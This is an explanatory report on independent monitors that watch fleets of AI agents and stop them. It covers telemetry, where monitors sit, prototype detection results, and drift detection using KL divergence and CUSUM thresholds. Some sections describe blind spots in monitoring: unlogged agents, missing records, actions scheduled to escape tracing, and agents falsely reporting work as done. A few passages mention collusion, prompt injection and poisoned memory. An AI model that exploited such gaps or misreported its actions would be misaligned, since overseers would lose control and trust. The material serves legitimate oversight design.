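# Independent monitoring agents that watch other AI agents and stop them

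## What an independent monitoring agent is

An independent monitoring agent is a system that watches AI agents, compares their behaviour with limits that people set in advance, and pauses or stops agents that cross them. It runs separately from the agents, so a fault in one of them need not disable it, and nobody has to rely on an agent to stop itself. Vendors and researchers also use "guardian agent" and "sentinel agent" for much the same thing, and "monitor" covers all three.

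Such systems are needed because agents act directly, often faster than anybody can follow. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, whereas an agent changes files, sends messages and spends money. The share of agents' tools that act directly in this way rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026).

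### The basic terms

Suppose a family asks a program to book a train to the coast for under £150. The program searches for fares, finds that the direct train is full, and pays for a route with one change. This program is an AI agent, meaning that it is built on an AI model and pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, here a search page and a payment form. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. By that definition, a program that answers one question and stops is not an agent. The whole sequence from the first search to the payment is called the agent's trajectory.

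Suppose the family has three agents, one for trains, one for hotels and one for the household calendar. The agents, the calendar, the payment card and the messages between the agents form an agent fabric, which is a set of agents and the tools, data and channels that connect them, operating as one system. The agents don't have to exchange messages to form a fabric. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both read and write.

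A monitor for this small fabric could be a program at the card issuer that receives a record of every payment, adds up the day's spending and can freeze the card. The family might let the agents keep running as long as they spend less than £600 a day and make no more than three payments an hour. Those measured conditions are the risk envelope. A stop condition is a rule, set before anything goes wrong, that ties a measurement to a response, such as "If the day's spending passes £600, freeze the card." The stop action here is freezing the card, but it could be milder, such as refusing one payment, or harsher, such as shutting down all three agents.

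Despite the name, the monitor doesn't have to be an AI agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the choice between agents, conventional rules and a mixture of the two as an open research question. Rules can offer formal guarantees but cover few unforeseen failures. A monitor that is an agent is unreliable in the same ways as the agents it watches, which raises the question of what should monitor it.

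### Observe, measure, compare, act, revise

A monitor works in a loop of five steps. It observes by collecting telemetry, the records of tool calls, messages, costs, errors and permissions used. It measures by turning those records into quantities, such as pounds spent per hour. It compares each quantity with a limit, and it acts if the quantity is over the limit. The last step, usually done by people, is to revise the limit based on what happened. If the monitor froze the card over a hotel deposit that the family wanted to pay, the £600 limit may have been too low.

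Each step depends on the ones before it. If the agents have a second card and the monitor receives no records from it, even a well-chosen spending limit won't stop purchases on that card.

Several familiar tools do part of this work. A dashboard measures what an agent does and shows the result to a person. It cannot act, so if that person is away, the agent's payments continue. Orchid Security, which sells a product in this field, writes in The Hacker News that many stand-alone oversight platforms lean towards observation, which does not amount to control.

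Access control does act, but it judges one request at a time. May this agent use this card? The answer is yes for the first payment and yes again for the fortieth, because a plain permission check keeps no memory of what came before. (Once somebody adds a counter that refuses the eleventh payment in an hour, the access control has started to do a monitor's job, and in real products the border is blurred.)

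Testing before deployment can examine long sequences of actions, but only those the testers thought to set up. Developers design agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, nobody can list every action sequence and failure beforehand. The paper also says that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. Some engineers would rather focus on restricting what agents can do in the first place. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such restrictions matter, but reply that they work only against failures somebody predicted. That seems right, and it supports adding a monitor while keeping the permission checks, which can refuse a forbidden action before it does any harm.

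### An invented company with 200 purchasing agents

A hypothetical company might run 200 purchasing agents that can order goods, pay suppliers and message one another. If each agent carried out 5,000 actions a day, a monitor would have to check a million a day, or between 11 and 12 every second. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each action would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need nearly 350 clerks to check everything.

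Few real companies look like this yet. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent assigns sub-tasks to others. Elsewhere, agents interacted more or less by accident, through shared documents and calendars.

Some problems at the invented company are visible in a single action. For example, an agent misplaces a decimal point and pays €48,000 on an invoice for €4,800. Comparing the payment record with the invoice is enough to catch the error, and a simple rule that the amounts must match would block the payment.

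A monitor can detect other problems only by looking at the agent's whole trajectory. For example, an agent orders printer toner for €300, receives no confirmation because the supplier's system is slow, and orders again. By evening it has placed 40 orders, worth €12,000. Each order has an approved supplier, a fair price and an amount well within the agent's authority, so a monitor that checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

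Some problems exist only across agents. Suppose a packaging supplier cuts its prices by 2%, and within a week 140 of the 200 agents have moved their packaging orders to it. Each agent has chosen the cheapest offer, as its instructions require, and each trajectory looks sensible on its own. But the invented company now depends on one supplier for most of its packaging, and a fire in that supplier's warehouse would delay most of its shipments. To detect this, a monitor has to count orders across all the agents.

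Researchers have emphasized this last kind of problem because safeguards on individual agents miss it. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes failures in which no single agent is at fault and the harm comes from how several agents interact over many rounds. It distinguishes attributing such failures from the simpler tasks of noticing that the system's final output is wrong and tracing an error to one agent or tool. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) gives a similar reason for putting security in a separate component. An individual agent has access only to its own part of the conversation, and collusion between agents may be visible only in the whole conversation.

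### False alarms, missed harm and delay

A monitor can let harmful actions through, and it can flag or block acceptable ones. Suppose the monitor at the invented company examines 1,000 payments, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are acceptable. It blocks 8 of the harmful payments and lets 2 through, so its false negative rate, the share of harmful actions that it lets through, is 20%. It also blocks 99 of the acceptable payments, so its false positive rate, the share of acceptable actions that it flags or blocks, is 10%. Only 8 of the 107 payments it blocked were harmful.

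That imbalance arises because harm is rare, and it gets worse with volume. With a false positive rate of just 1%, a million mostly acceptable actions a day would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Gosmar and Dahl's best-performing prototype had a false positive rate of 0.11 on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. At the invented company, that rate would mean about 110,000 false alarms a day. The rate may well not carry over from those messages to purchases, but even a tenth as many alarms would overwhelm a team of reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

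The people who run a monitor can usually choose how strict its limit is. A stricter limit catches more harm but also interrupts more good work.

Even a correct alarm may come too late. Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of a problem and the alarm. The invented company has spent €1,500 if the monitor raises the alarm at the fifth toner order, and €12,000 if it does so at the end of the day. In a real case from March 2026, mentioned by Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. In that time, a single agent at the invented company would carry out more than 400 actions, and the whole fleet more than 83,000.

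An alarm must also lead to a stop that works. In 152 of the 695 incidents coded in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In another 42, somebody recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent, override it or hand the task to a person, but did not regain control. These counts don't show how often agents fail, because the sample contains only failures. They probably also understate the share of errors that go undetected, because an error nobody ever discovers cannot be included.

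### Where the idea came from

Engineers have long used automatic supervisors. The small computers inside machines commonly have a watchdog timer, a countdown that the computer must restart at regular intervals. If a fault prevents this, the timer runs out, puts the equipment into a safe state and reboots the computer. Spacecraft carry a version that restarts with every command from Earth. When it runs out, the craft can switch to backup radio hardware on its own, since an instruction to do so might never arrive.

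Like a monitoring agent, a watchdog timer is separate from the system it supervises and responds automatically when a limit is passed. But it only detects silence, and a malfunctioning AI agent is often busy. An agent that orders toner for the fortieth time, for example, would not trigger it. A monitor for AI agents has to measure what they do, which is much harder to set a limit on.

The commercial label "guardian agents" comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025), which described them in a June press release as AI-based technologies for trustworthy and secure interactions with AI. Gartner divided them by use into reviewers, which check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use; monitors, which track what agents do so that a person or another AI can follow up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions and permissions during operation. Gartner's "monitor" is narrower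 than the word as used above because only the protector has the power to stop an agent. More recently, Gartner analyst Shiva Varma included automatic halts for threshold violations among the controls for the most autonomous agents, as reported in ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*. The firm also wants companies to keep the guardian layer independent of the platforms that host the agents.

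Other publications have widely repeated Gartner's forecasts for guardian agents. In 2025 Gartner predicted that guardian agents would take at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) gives later figures: businesses spend less than 1% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents today and will spend 5 to 7% by 2028. Gartner named the guardian agent market and sells advice on it, and its estimates are not evidence that the products work. Its February 2026 market guide, as quoted in Orchid Security's article, calls current deployments "mainly prototypes or pilots".

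Academic versions of the idea appeared in 2025. He et al. proposed an overseer, built on a language model, that observes the other agents, analyses their interactions and can intervene. They assumed that nobody had compromised the overseer. Gosmar and Dahl divided the job between sentinels, which detect trouble, and a coordinator, which sets the policy and can quarantine an agent.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, makes the broadest case for monitors. It comes from Partnership on AI, which brings together industry, academia and civil society, and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft helped write it. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks agents as they act, flags anomalies, and either halts the agents or escalates to a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether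 anyone can reverse them, and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do, such as keeping a memory between sessions or choosing its own tools. By that standard, the invented company should watch payments closely, since money is hard to get back, and could monitor price look-ups much less closely.

According to the report, agents are already expensive to run, and monitoring can add comparable costs. A poorly calibrated monitor can also overwhelm operators with alarms or miss critical failures. Some of the expense depends on design. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the classifiers that Anthropic, an AI developer, uses to screen its models' outputs. These once added 23% to computing costs and now add about 1%, because a light check covers all the traffic and the expensive analysis runs only on the small share it flags. The saving may be smaller for a fleet of agents, whose tool use and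 messages also need monitoring. Partnership on AI found in a later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, that the software frameworks companies use to build agents do not consistently produce the records that monitoring requires.

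## What a monitor observes and where it is placed

A monitor can act only on the records it receives, which depend partly on what a company logs and partly on where the company places the monitor. A monitor that runs beside a single agent receives different records than one that copies every message in the system.

### Telemetry

Different kinds of telemetry reveal different failures. The examples here come from the invented company with 200 purchasing agents.

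| Record | Failure it can reveal | Example at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments | A wrong, forbidden or repeated action | An agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 |
| Results from tools | An action that failed without the agent noticing | A supplier's website rejects an order, and the agent reports the goods as bought |
| Messages between agents | An error or a malicious instruction that spreads | One agent wrongly tells twelve others that a supplier has gone bankrupt |
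| Memory reads and writes | False information that outlasts the task it came from | An agent saves an old price list and uses it for weeks |
| Identity and permissions | An action outside an agent's authority | A stationery agent opens the payroll records |
| Cost | A loop or wasted work | An agent that normally uses €2 of computing a day has used €90 by noon |
| Latency | An agent that is stuck or waiting | Two agents each wait for the other to close a spreadsheet |
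| Errors | A broken tool, or an agent that keeps retrying | The same search fails 60 times in ten minutes |

A monitor can easily compare cost, latency and error counts with numerical limits, but these measurements rarely show what went wrong. An agent that used €90 of computing might be stuck in a loop, or it might be doing a legitimate large task such as the annual stocktake. Messages and tool arguments give more information, but something has to interpret them, and if that is a language model, its operators must choose what it may read. Messages and arguments also often contain personal data, which a company may have a duty to keep to a minimum.

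At the invented company, the record of one toner order might look like this:

```
record number      48,213
time               5 October 2026, 10:42:17
agent              purchasing-117
task               restock printer room
authority          office manager, up to €500 per order
tool               place_order
arguments          toner, 4 cartridges, €300, supplier 22
permission check   allowed
result             no confirmation after 30 seconds
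memory             wrote "toner order not confirmed"
computing cost     €0.02
recorded by        order gateway
```

The monitor can recognise a repeated order from the arguments and the missing confirmation. If the company had logged only the agent's name and the tool, the monitor could not tell three toner orders from three orders for different things.

Banks are working out which of these fields they need. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), an international body that looks for risks to the financial system, asked for comments on draft practices for adopting AI. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* recommends that firms be able to tell an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software, which may mean giving each agent its own identifier. Depending on the use, the trace of an action might also cover what the agent retrieved, which memory it read, which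 tools it called, what triggered the action and how it was authorised.

The bank also wants firms to keep enough records to reconstruct who authorised an important action, within what scope, and how that authority changed as agents passed work along. Suppose agent 117 at the invented company asks a payment agent, which is allowed to pay any supplier up to €20,000, to pay for the toner. If the payment agent's record doesn't trace the request back to the office manager and the €500 limit, a €5,000 toner payment would look properly authorised.

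JPMorgan Chase would let the level of detail vary with the risk, and it calls many practices for governing agents "nascent" and not yet uniform across the industry. Its response is therefore better evidence of what a large bank thinks it will need than of what banks already record.

### Four places to put a monitor

The invented company could run a small monitoring program, called a sidecar, beside each agent on the same machine. The agent sends each order to its sidecar, which either passes it on or refuses it. The sidecar can block an action before it happens, and the delay is small because the check is local. But it covers only one agent. If 140 agents move their packaging orders to the same supplier, each of their sidecars receives only a few ordinary orders. The company would also have to maintain 200 copies, and Gosmar and Dahl think this overhead may not be justified for very small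 agents or those that exchange a great many messages.

Alternatively, the company could send all orders through a proxy, which checks each one against the same rules before forwarding it to the supplier. This also allows blocking, and because the proxy handles orders from all 200 agents, it can count how many go to one packaging supplier. But every order has to wait for the proxy, and a fault in it can halt all purchasing. The proxy also misses anything that takes another route, such as two agents coordinating through a shared spreadsheet.

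How long the orders wait depends mainly on how the proxy checks them. Gosmar and Dahl cite measurements in which the messaging protocol added about 7 milliseconds each time one agent handed work to another. In their own laptop test, simple rules took well under a millisecond per message, while a language model took about 9.5 seconds. At that speed, checking the invented company's million daily actions would keep about 110 such laptops busy around the clock. Better hardware would reduce both the delay and the number of machines, but it still makes sense to run the rules first and send a model only the cases they can't settle.

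A listener avoids the wait by subscribing to the channel on which agents exchange messages. It receives a copy of each message while the original goes to its recipient, so it adds almost no delay but cannot block anything. Suppose one of the company's agents announces, wrongly, that a supplier has a new bank account. The listener might raise an alarm a second later, but another agent may already have sent money there. The alarm can still lead to a stop action that prevents the next message. A listener's main advantage is that it receives the whole conversation and can build up a graph of which agents influence which. It misses actions that agents carry out without sending a message.

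The company could also put the monitor in the operating system of the machines the agents run on. Whatever software an agent uses, it has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recorded these requests along with the text that agents exchanged with their AI models, and matched the two by timing, by which program had started which, and by details such as file names that appeared in both. An ordinary application log might record only that an agent ran a script, whereas this method also records what the script did.

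In one test, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments, received the same error each time and tried again. The monitoring system detected the unusual use of resources, and a second language model identified the loop. In another test, six coding agents delayed one another by locking files that the others needed. Recording agents' activity made three programming tasks take 0.4 to 4.9% longer.

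Zheng and colleagues built a tool to observe, not to block. An operating system can refuse a request, but harmful and legitimate requests may look identical at that level. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLoupe* that a change to a system file can be harmless or malicious depending only on the instruction that led to it.

Bao and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier method. Suppose an agent at the invented company schedules an order for midnight and finishes its task, and the server's own scheduler places the order hours later. A log from the agent's software ends with the scheduling, and a system log includes the midnight order but not the conversation that prompted it. AgentSight also misses the order because it follows only programs that descend from the agent. Bao and colleagues' tool attaches a label to each file an agent writes and passes the label to any program that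 later opens the file. It slowed tasks by 4.5 to 8.0% and worked in two case studies, but they have not measured how often labels go missing or spread to unrelated activity.

Gosmar and Dahl also describe a hybrid, because no single position covers everything. The invented company might put a proxy in front of payments and use a listener for the rest of the agents' conversation.

### What two prototypes detected

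Gosmar and Dahl tested their sentinel by having it listen to messages between three agents that planned trips together. One agent organised the itinerary, one looked up facts and one proposed bookings. The sentinel checked each message against text patterns typical of attacks, looked for unusual bursts of messages and could also use a language model to produce a risk score. To quarantine an agent, the coordinator dropped that agent's later messages.

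In the paper's original September 2025 version, the sentinel detected all 162 synthetic attacks. Of these, 110 were prompt injections, which are instructions placed in text to override an agent's own. Another 49 tried to extract confidential data, and 3 tested for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

This result shows that the parts can work together, but little more. The test contained no harmless messages, so a program that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. The researchers did not test the components separately, so it is unclear whether the rules or the model made the detections. Three hallucinations are too few to establish a detection rate, since a detector that misses half of all hallucinations would still catch all three one time in eight. Quarantine was off during the test, so it provided no evidence about whether the system can stop agents.

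A revised version of the paper answers some of these objections with the 1,000-message test mentioned earlier. The best language model caught 419 of the 500 attacks and wrongly flagged 57 harmless messages. The rules alone caught 130 attacks, all easy cases, and wrongly flagged 50 harmless messages. Adding the rules to the best model caught no further attacks and raised false alarms to 84, but the rules did help a more cautious model.

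Gosmar and Dahl also tried the rules and the behavioural check on 100 longer conversations. The behavioural check caught 40 of 50 hostile conversations but also flagged all 25 in which somebody had a good reason to repeat a question. It might also flag a purchasing agent that asks for the same price every morning. Neither version tested for collusion between agents, which is one of the main reasons for having a separate sentinel.

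A monitor can also look for departures from normal behaviour. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, presented at a conference in May 2026) describes a system of this kind with three layers. The first logs when each agent starts and finishes, and every model call and tool use, along with durations, the amount of text processed and the text itself. The second flags abnormal logs. In the third, two agents built on language models identify the type of failure and trace it to the agent where it began.

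The second layer uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress data and then try to rebuild it. The researchers trained them only on normal runs, so the networks rebuild normal logs well and unusual ones badly. A rebuilding error above a set limit raises the alarm. One network works on measurements such as duration, another on text, and a third combines the two.

Solomon and colleagues collected over 2,000 normal runs of each of seven applications, including a trip planner and a team of property agents. They tested each detector on 200 logs, half of which contained failures. In the main results, the combined detector classified 75% of logs correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. It caught 77% of the failures and flagged 27% of the normal runs. Its F1 score, which balances the share of failures caught against the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.754.

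If the invented company's agents completed 10,000 normal tasks a day, a false positive rate of 27% would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The classifying agent in the third layer cut false positives by about 60%, which would leave more than 1,000.

Accuracy varied widely between types of failure. The combined detector was 94% accurate when a web page contained planted instructions, but 48% accurate, no better than chance, when somebody had poisoned the agents' stored data. The text-only detector reached about 72% on poisoned data, probably because poisoning changes what agents write more than how long they take. For hallucinations, measurements such as duration did slightly better than text, at least in an application built to provoke them. These differences are a good reason to collect both text and measurements.

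The detector took 0.057 seconds on average to reach a decision and made no paid calls to a language model, while the fastest judge based on a language model took 8.4 seconds. Training took less than five minutes on a graphics processor, or a little over an hour without one, but some changes, such as replacing a tool, require retraining. The 0.057 seconds includes only the time needed to assess a log, so the detection delay may be much longer if the failure began many steps earlier.

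### Gaps in coverage

A monitor set up for 200 agents does not automatically cover a new one. Suppose an employee of the invented company connects her own agent to the purchasing system and gives it her password. The agent has no sidecar, and the purchasing system records its orders as hers. A proxy on the only route to suppliers would still receive those orders, though it might not detect that an agent placed them. The company could also give every approved agent an identifier and look for purchases that lack one but were made too quickly for a person.

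Agents on other suppliers' platforms are harder to monitor. If a freight company's agent negotiates deliveries with the invented company's agents, the monitor receives the messages but not the freight agent's tool calls or memory. JPMorgan Chase acknowledges that overseeing agents bought from a supplier may depend on information from that supplier, and asks for policies that require suppliers to share enough of it.

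Even with cooperation, the logs may not combine into a consistent record. In *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents*, Biswas argues that we cannot assume any observer sees everything in a distributed system. Messages take time to travel, so agent A may have moved on to something else by the time agent B's report arrives. Biswas proposes that each agent have a log manager that records its messages and changes of state, and that a monitor combine those logs into a snapshot. If the clocks are synchronised, a snapshot can show whether three agents have all finished. But it is not guaranteed to show what agent A was doing when agent B made a payment, which an investigator may need to know if the payment was a duplicate.

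Missing logs are ambiguous. An agent that sends no records for ten minutes may be idle, or its logging may have failed while it continues to buy things. Numbering the records helps, since a jump from 48,213 to 48,215 means one is missing. Bao and colleagues mark captured text that arrives incomplete so that nobody mistakes it for the full text. The monitor can also stop reporting, and Gosmar and Dahl suggest that sentinels report their own status so that other components can detect a crash.

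Records that the agent wrote itself deserve less trust. An agent might log "toner ordered and confirmed" when the supplier never replied. Ramasamy S, who responded to the FSB as an individual, defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct behaviour from evidence rather than from what the system reports about itself. For the toner order, that evidence could be the gateway's record, the supplier's confirmation or the bank statement. The agent's account is still worth keeping because it may give a reason for the order that the gateway never received. The monitor can also compare that account with the gateway's record and raise an alarm when they disagree.

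## Detecting drift from normal behaviour

Even with good records, a monitor needs a baseline, a record of the agent's normal behaviour, to compare them with. Drift is a lasting change away from that baseline. An agent has drifted if its error rate rises and stays up, but six mistakes one afternoon don't count as drift if it makes none the next day.

### How a baseline is built and why it ages

To build a baseline for agent 117 at the invented company, somebody picks a period in which the agent worked well, checks a sample of its orders, and stores how often it called each tool, how much it spent and how often its orders failed. The baseline should also include how much these figures varied, because spending €1,500 in a day is unusual if the agent usually spends between €900 and €1,100, but normal if it usually spends anything from €200 to €2,000.

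The baseline period has to be long enough to include uncommon but normal actions. Suppose agent 117 contacts a supplier in 5% of its interactions. A baseline of 20 interactions has a 36% chance of containing no such contact, and the monitor would then treat the next contact as new behaviour.

Even a good baseline can become wrong when an agent's context, tools, underlying model or environment changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) defines an agent as a system whose behaviour can change with any of these.

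Changing the model an agent runs on may disrupt drift detection more than any other change. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) took a monitor's baseline from agents built on one open model, then used the monitor unchanged on agents built on another. Although the tasks and tools were the same, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random healthy one, was 0.527, where guessing gives 0.5. With a new baseline from the second model, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

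Changing an agent's prompt can also change its normal behaviour. If the invented company tells its agents to compare three suppliers before every order, price searches might triple overnight. Calls to new tools may not be counted at all. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts calls to the tools in its training data, and points out that if an agent uses only new tools, every count is zero. The workload can also change while the agent stays the same, as when the annual stocktake brings in ten times the usual orders.

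Memory changes an agent more gradually. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as always choosing the cheapest option, and then set them unrelated professional tasks. The models moved 38 to 83% of the critical tool settings towards worse values, compared with 5 to 12% with neutral memories. In one case, a memory that the user was relaxed about risk led an agent to make a private code repository public. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates are a worst case. But the memories contained no malicious instructions, and a purchasing agent could pick up similar ones in ordinary use.

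### Harmless change and harmful drift

A change in behaviour may be an improvement. Suppose agent 117 starts searching for prices twice as often because a new supplier has opened nearby, and the company pays less for paper as a result. Agent 118 also searches twice as often, but because it keeps losing the results. A monitor that counts searches would flag both agents.

*DriftGuard* (2026) therefore measures actions and outcomes separately. It looks for changes in the tools an agent chooses, the arguments it supplies and the order of its calls. It then checks whether the agent completed the task, broke a policy or carried out an attacker's instruction. The invented company could do the same by comparing the rise in searches with prices paid, duplicate orders and mismatched invoices.

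Outcomes are better evidence of harm than measures of behaviour, but they often arrive late. For example, a supplier may take a month to complain about an unpaid bill. Measures of behaviour are useful if they change sooner, and the company has to test whether they do. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a signal as an early warning only if it raises the alarm before the measure of accuracy does, keeps false alarms within the limit, and does both across several models.

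### Comparing distributions over a sliding window

One way to detect a change in behaviour is to compare how often an agent uses each tool now with how often it did so in the baseline. The monitor keeps a window of, say, the last 1,000 calls, and drops the oldest call whenever a new one arrives. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns the difference between the two sets of frequencies into one number:

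```
D = sum over all tools of  q × ln(q / p)

p = the tool's share of calls in the baseline
q = the tool's share of calls in the current window
```

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and positive otherwise. For agent 117, the calculation might look like this:

| Tool | Baseline share (p) | Current share (q) | q × ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search prices | 60% | 50% | −0.091 |
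| Place an order | 20% | 18% | −0.019 |
| Message a supplier | 15% | 14% | −0.010 |
| Change a supplier's record | 5% | 18% | +0.231 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Nearly all of the divergence comes from the last tool. The agent changes suppliers' records more than three times as often as before. Those records contain bank details, so somebody should find out why.

Whether 0.111 is a lot depends on how much divergence chance produces when the agent hasn't changed. For four tools and 1,000 calls, the average is about 0.0015. With a window of only 50 calls, it is about 0.03. A short window therefore needs a higher limit, while a long one responds slowly. At 5,000 actions a day, agent 117 takes almost five hours to fill a window of 1,000.

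If an agent calls a tool that never appeared in the baseline, p is zero and the divergence is infinite, so engineers usually give every tool a small baseline share. The divergence ignores the order of calls, so an agent that pays invoices before checking them has the same tool shares as one that pays them afterwards. A small lasting change may also never stand out from the noise in any single window.

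### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is designed for small lasting changes. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Instead of judging each window separately, it keeps a running total of the evidence:

```
S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio)
```

Suppose 2% of an agent's purchases normally contain an error, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 5%. After each purchase, the monitor divides the probability of the result at a 5% error rate by its probability at a 2% rate. It then adds the logarithm of that ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, to a running total. An error adds ln(0.05/0.02), or about 0.916. A correct purchase adds ln(0.95/0.98), or about −0.031, which lowers the total slightly.

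At the normal rate, the agent makes one error in 50 purchases. The error adds 0.916 and the 49 correct purchases subtract about 1.52, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At a 5% error rate, the agent makes one error in 20 purchases, the 19 correct ones subtract only 0.59, and the total rises by about 0.33 every 20 purchases. The zero in the formula stops the total from going negative. Without it, months of correct purchases would push the total far below zero, and later errors would have to cancel that out before the monitor raised an alarm.

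The company also needs a threshold. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a threshold of b guarantees an average of at least e^b observations before a false alarm. To average at least 100,000 actions before a false alarm, the company can set b to ln(100,000), or about 11.5.

To estimate the delay, divide the threshold by the total's average rise per action. That average rise is the KL divergence again, this time between an error rate of 5% and one of 2%:

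```
0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0163 per action
11.5 / 0.0163 ≈ 700 actions
```

At the invented company, one agent takes a little over three hours to perform 700 actions. It makes about 35 errors in that time, 21 more than usual. A bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) puts the average delay in this example at about 870 actions at most. If the agent suddenly starts failing at every action, the alarm triggers much sooner, because 13 errors in a row are enough.

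Methods other than CUSUM are unlikely to detect drift much faster. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false alarm rate. This holds if observations are independent and the error rates before and after the change are known.

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The guarantee is only a minimum, so the table also gives a rough estimate of the true average for this example, assuming errors are independent.

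| Threshold | Guaranteed average between false alarms | Estimated average between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1,000 actions | 110,000 actions | 420 actions |
| 9.2 | 10,000 actions | 1.1 million actions | 570 actions |
| 11.5 | 100,000 actions | 11 million actions | 710 actions |

Lowering the threshold from 11.5 to 6.9 detects drift about 280 actions sooner, which avoids about 14 errors, but makes false alarms 100 times as frequent. That could still be worthwhile for a single agent, which would take about three weeks to perform the 110,000 actions between false alarms. Because the guaranteed false alarm rate can be so far from the actual rate, it makes sense to set the threshold by experiment. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* uses the most sensitive setting that keeps the rate of alarms on unchanged data below a chosen limit.

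CUSUM's speed depends on the change the company tunes it to detect. If the test in this example is tuned to 5% but the error rate rises only to 3%, the total still tends to fall. Only a chance cluster of errors will then trigger the alarm, which takes about 13,000 actions on average. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of a wrongly tuned CUSUM leave this case out because they assume that the total rises after the change. The company could tune the test to 3% and detect such a rise in about 5,200 actions, but it would then need about 1,100 actions to detect a rise to 5%.

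The normal error rate also has to be stable. When a supplier's website fails, 40 orders may fail in a row, and the monitor will raise an alarm even though the agent is working as before. For a related test, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that errors don't have to be independent for the false alarm guarantee to hold, as long as the chance of an error, given everything that happened before, never exceeds the normal rate. The guarantee fails if that chance often exceeds the normal rate. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), an experiment with agents that predict their surroundings, the normal signal kept shifting, and CUSUM's false positive rate was over 95%. Those agents weren't built on language models, but seasons and busy days in purchasing could cause the same problem.

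### Testing many channels at once

A threshold that works for one agent can produce too many false alarms across a fleet. At a threshold of 6.9, one agent produces a false alarm about every three weeks, but 200 agents together produce about nine a day. If the company ran eight such tests on each agent, for cost, latency and so on, it could get about 70 false alarms a day.

The remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of tests grows. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) gives a formula by which 200 agents need a threshold of ln(200 × 100,000), or about 16.8. The guarantee of 20 days between false alarms then applies to the whole fleet rather than to each agent. The delay rises from 700 to about 1,030 actions. With 1,600 tests it would be about 1,160, so each additional test adds little delay.

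Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that a detector which eventually raises a false alarm cannot guarantee to everyone who acts on an alarm that, say, no more than 5% of alarms will be false. If no agent ever changes, the first alarm must be false, however late it arrives. They propose limiting errors in proportion to how long the monitor has been running.

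One of their methods also lowers the evidence needed from each agent when many agents show signs of change. This would help after a model update, which might affect all 200 agents slightly. Identifying which agents have changed can still take longer than detecting a change, so the company may want an early general alarm followed by a slower search for the affected agents.

### The Agent Stability Index

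A monitor can combine its measurements into one score instead of using many separate alarms. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposed an Agent Stability Index with 12 parts, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 30% | Similarity of answers, stability of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 25% | Which tools an agent chooses, in what order, and with what settings |
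| Coordination | 25% | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 20% | Length of answers, new kinds of error, how often people intervene |

The first 20 interactions of each workflow form the baseline. The index then covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and the monitor reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

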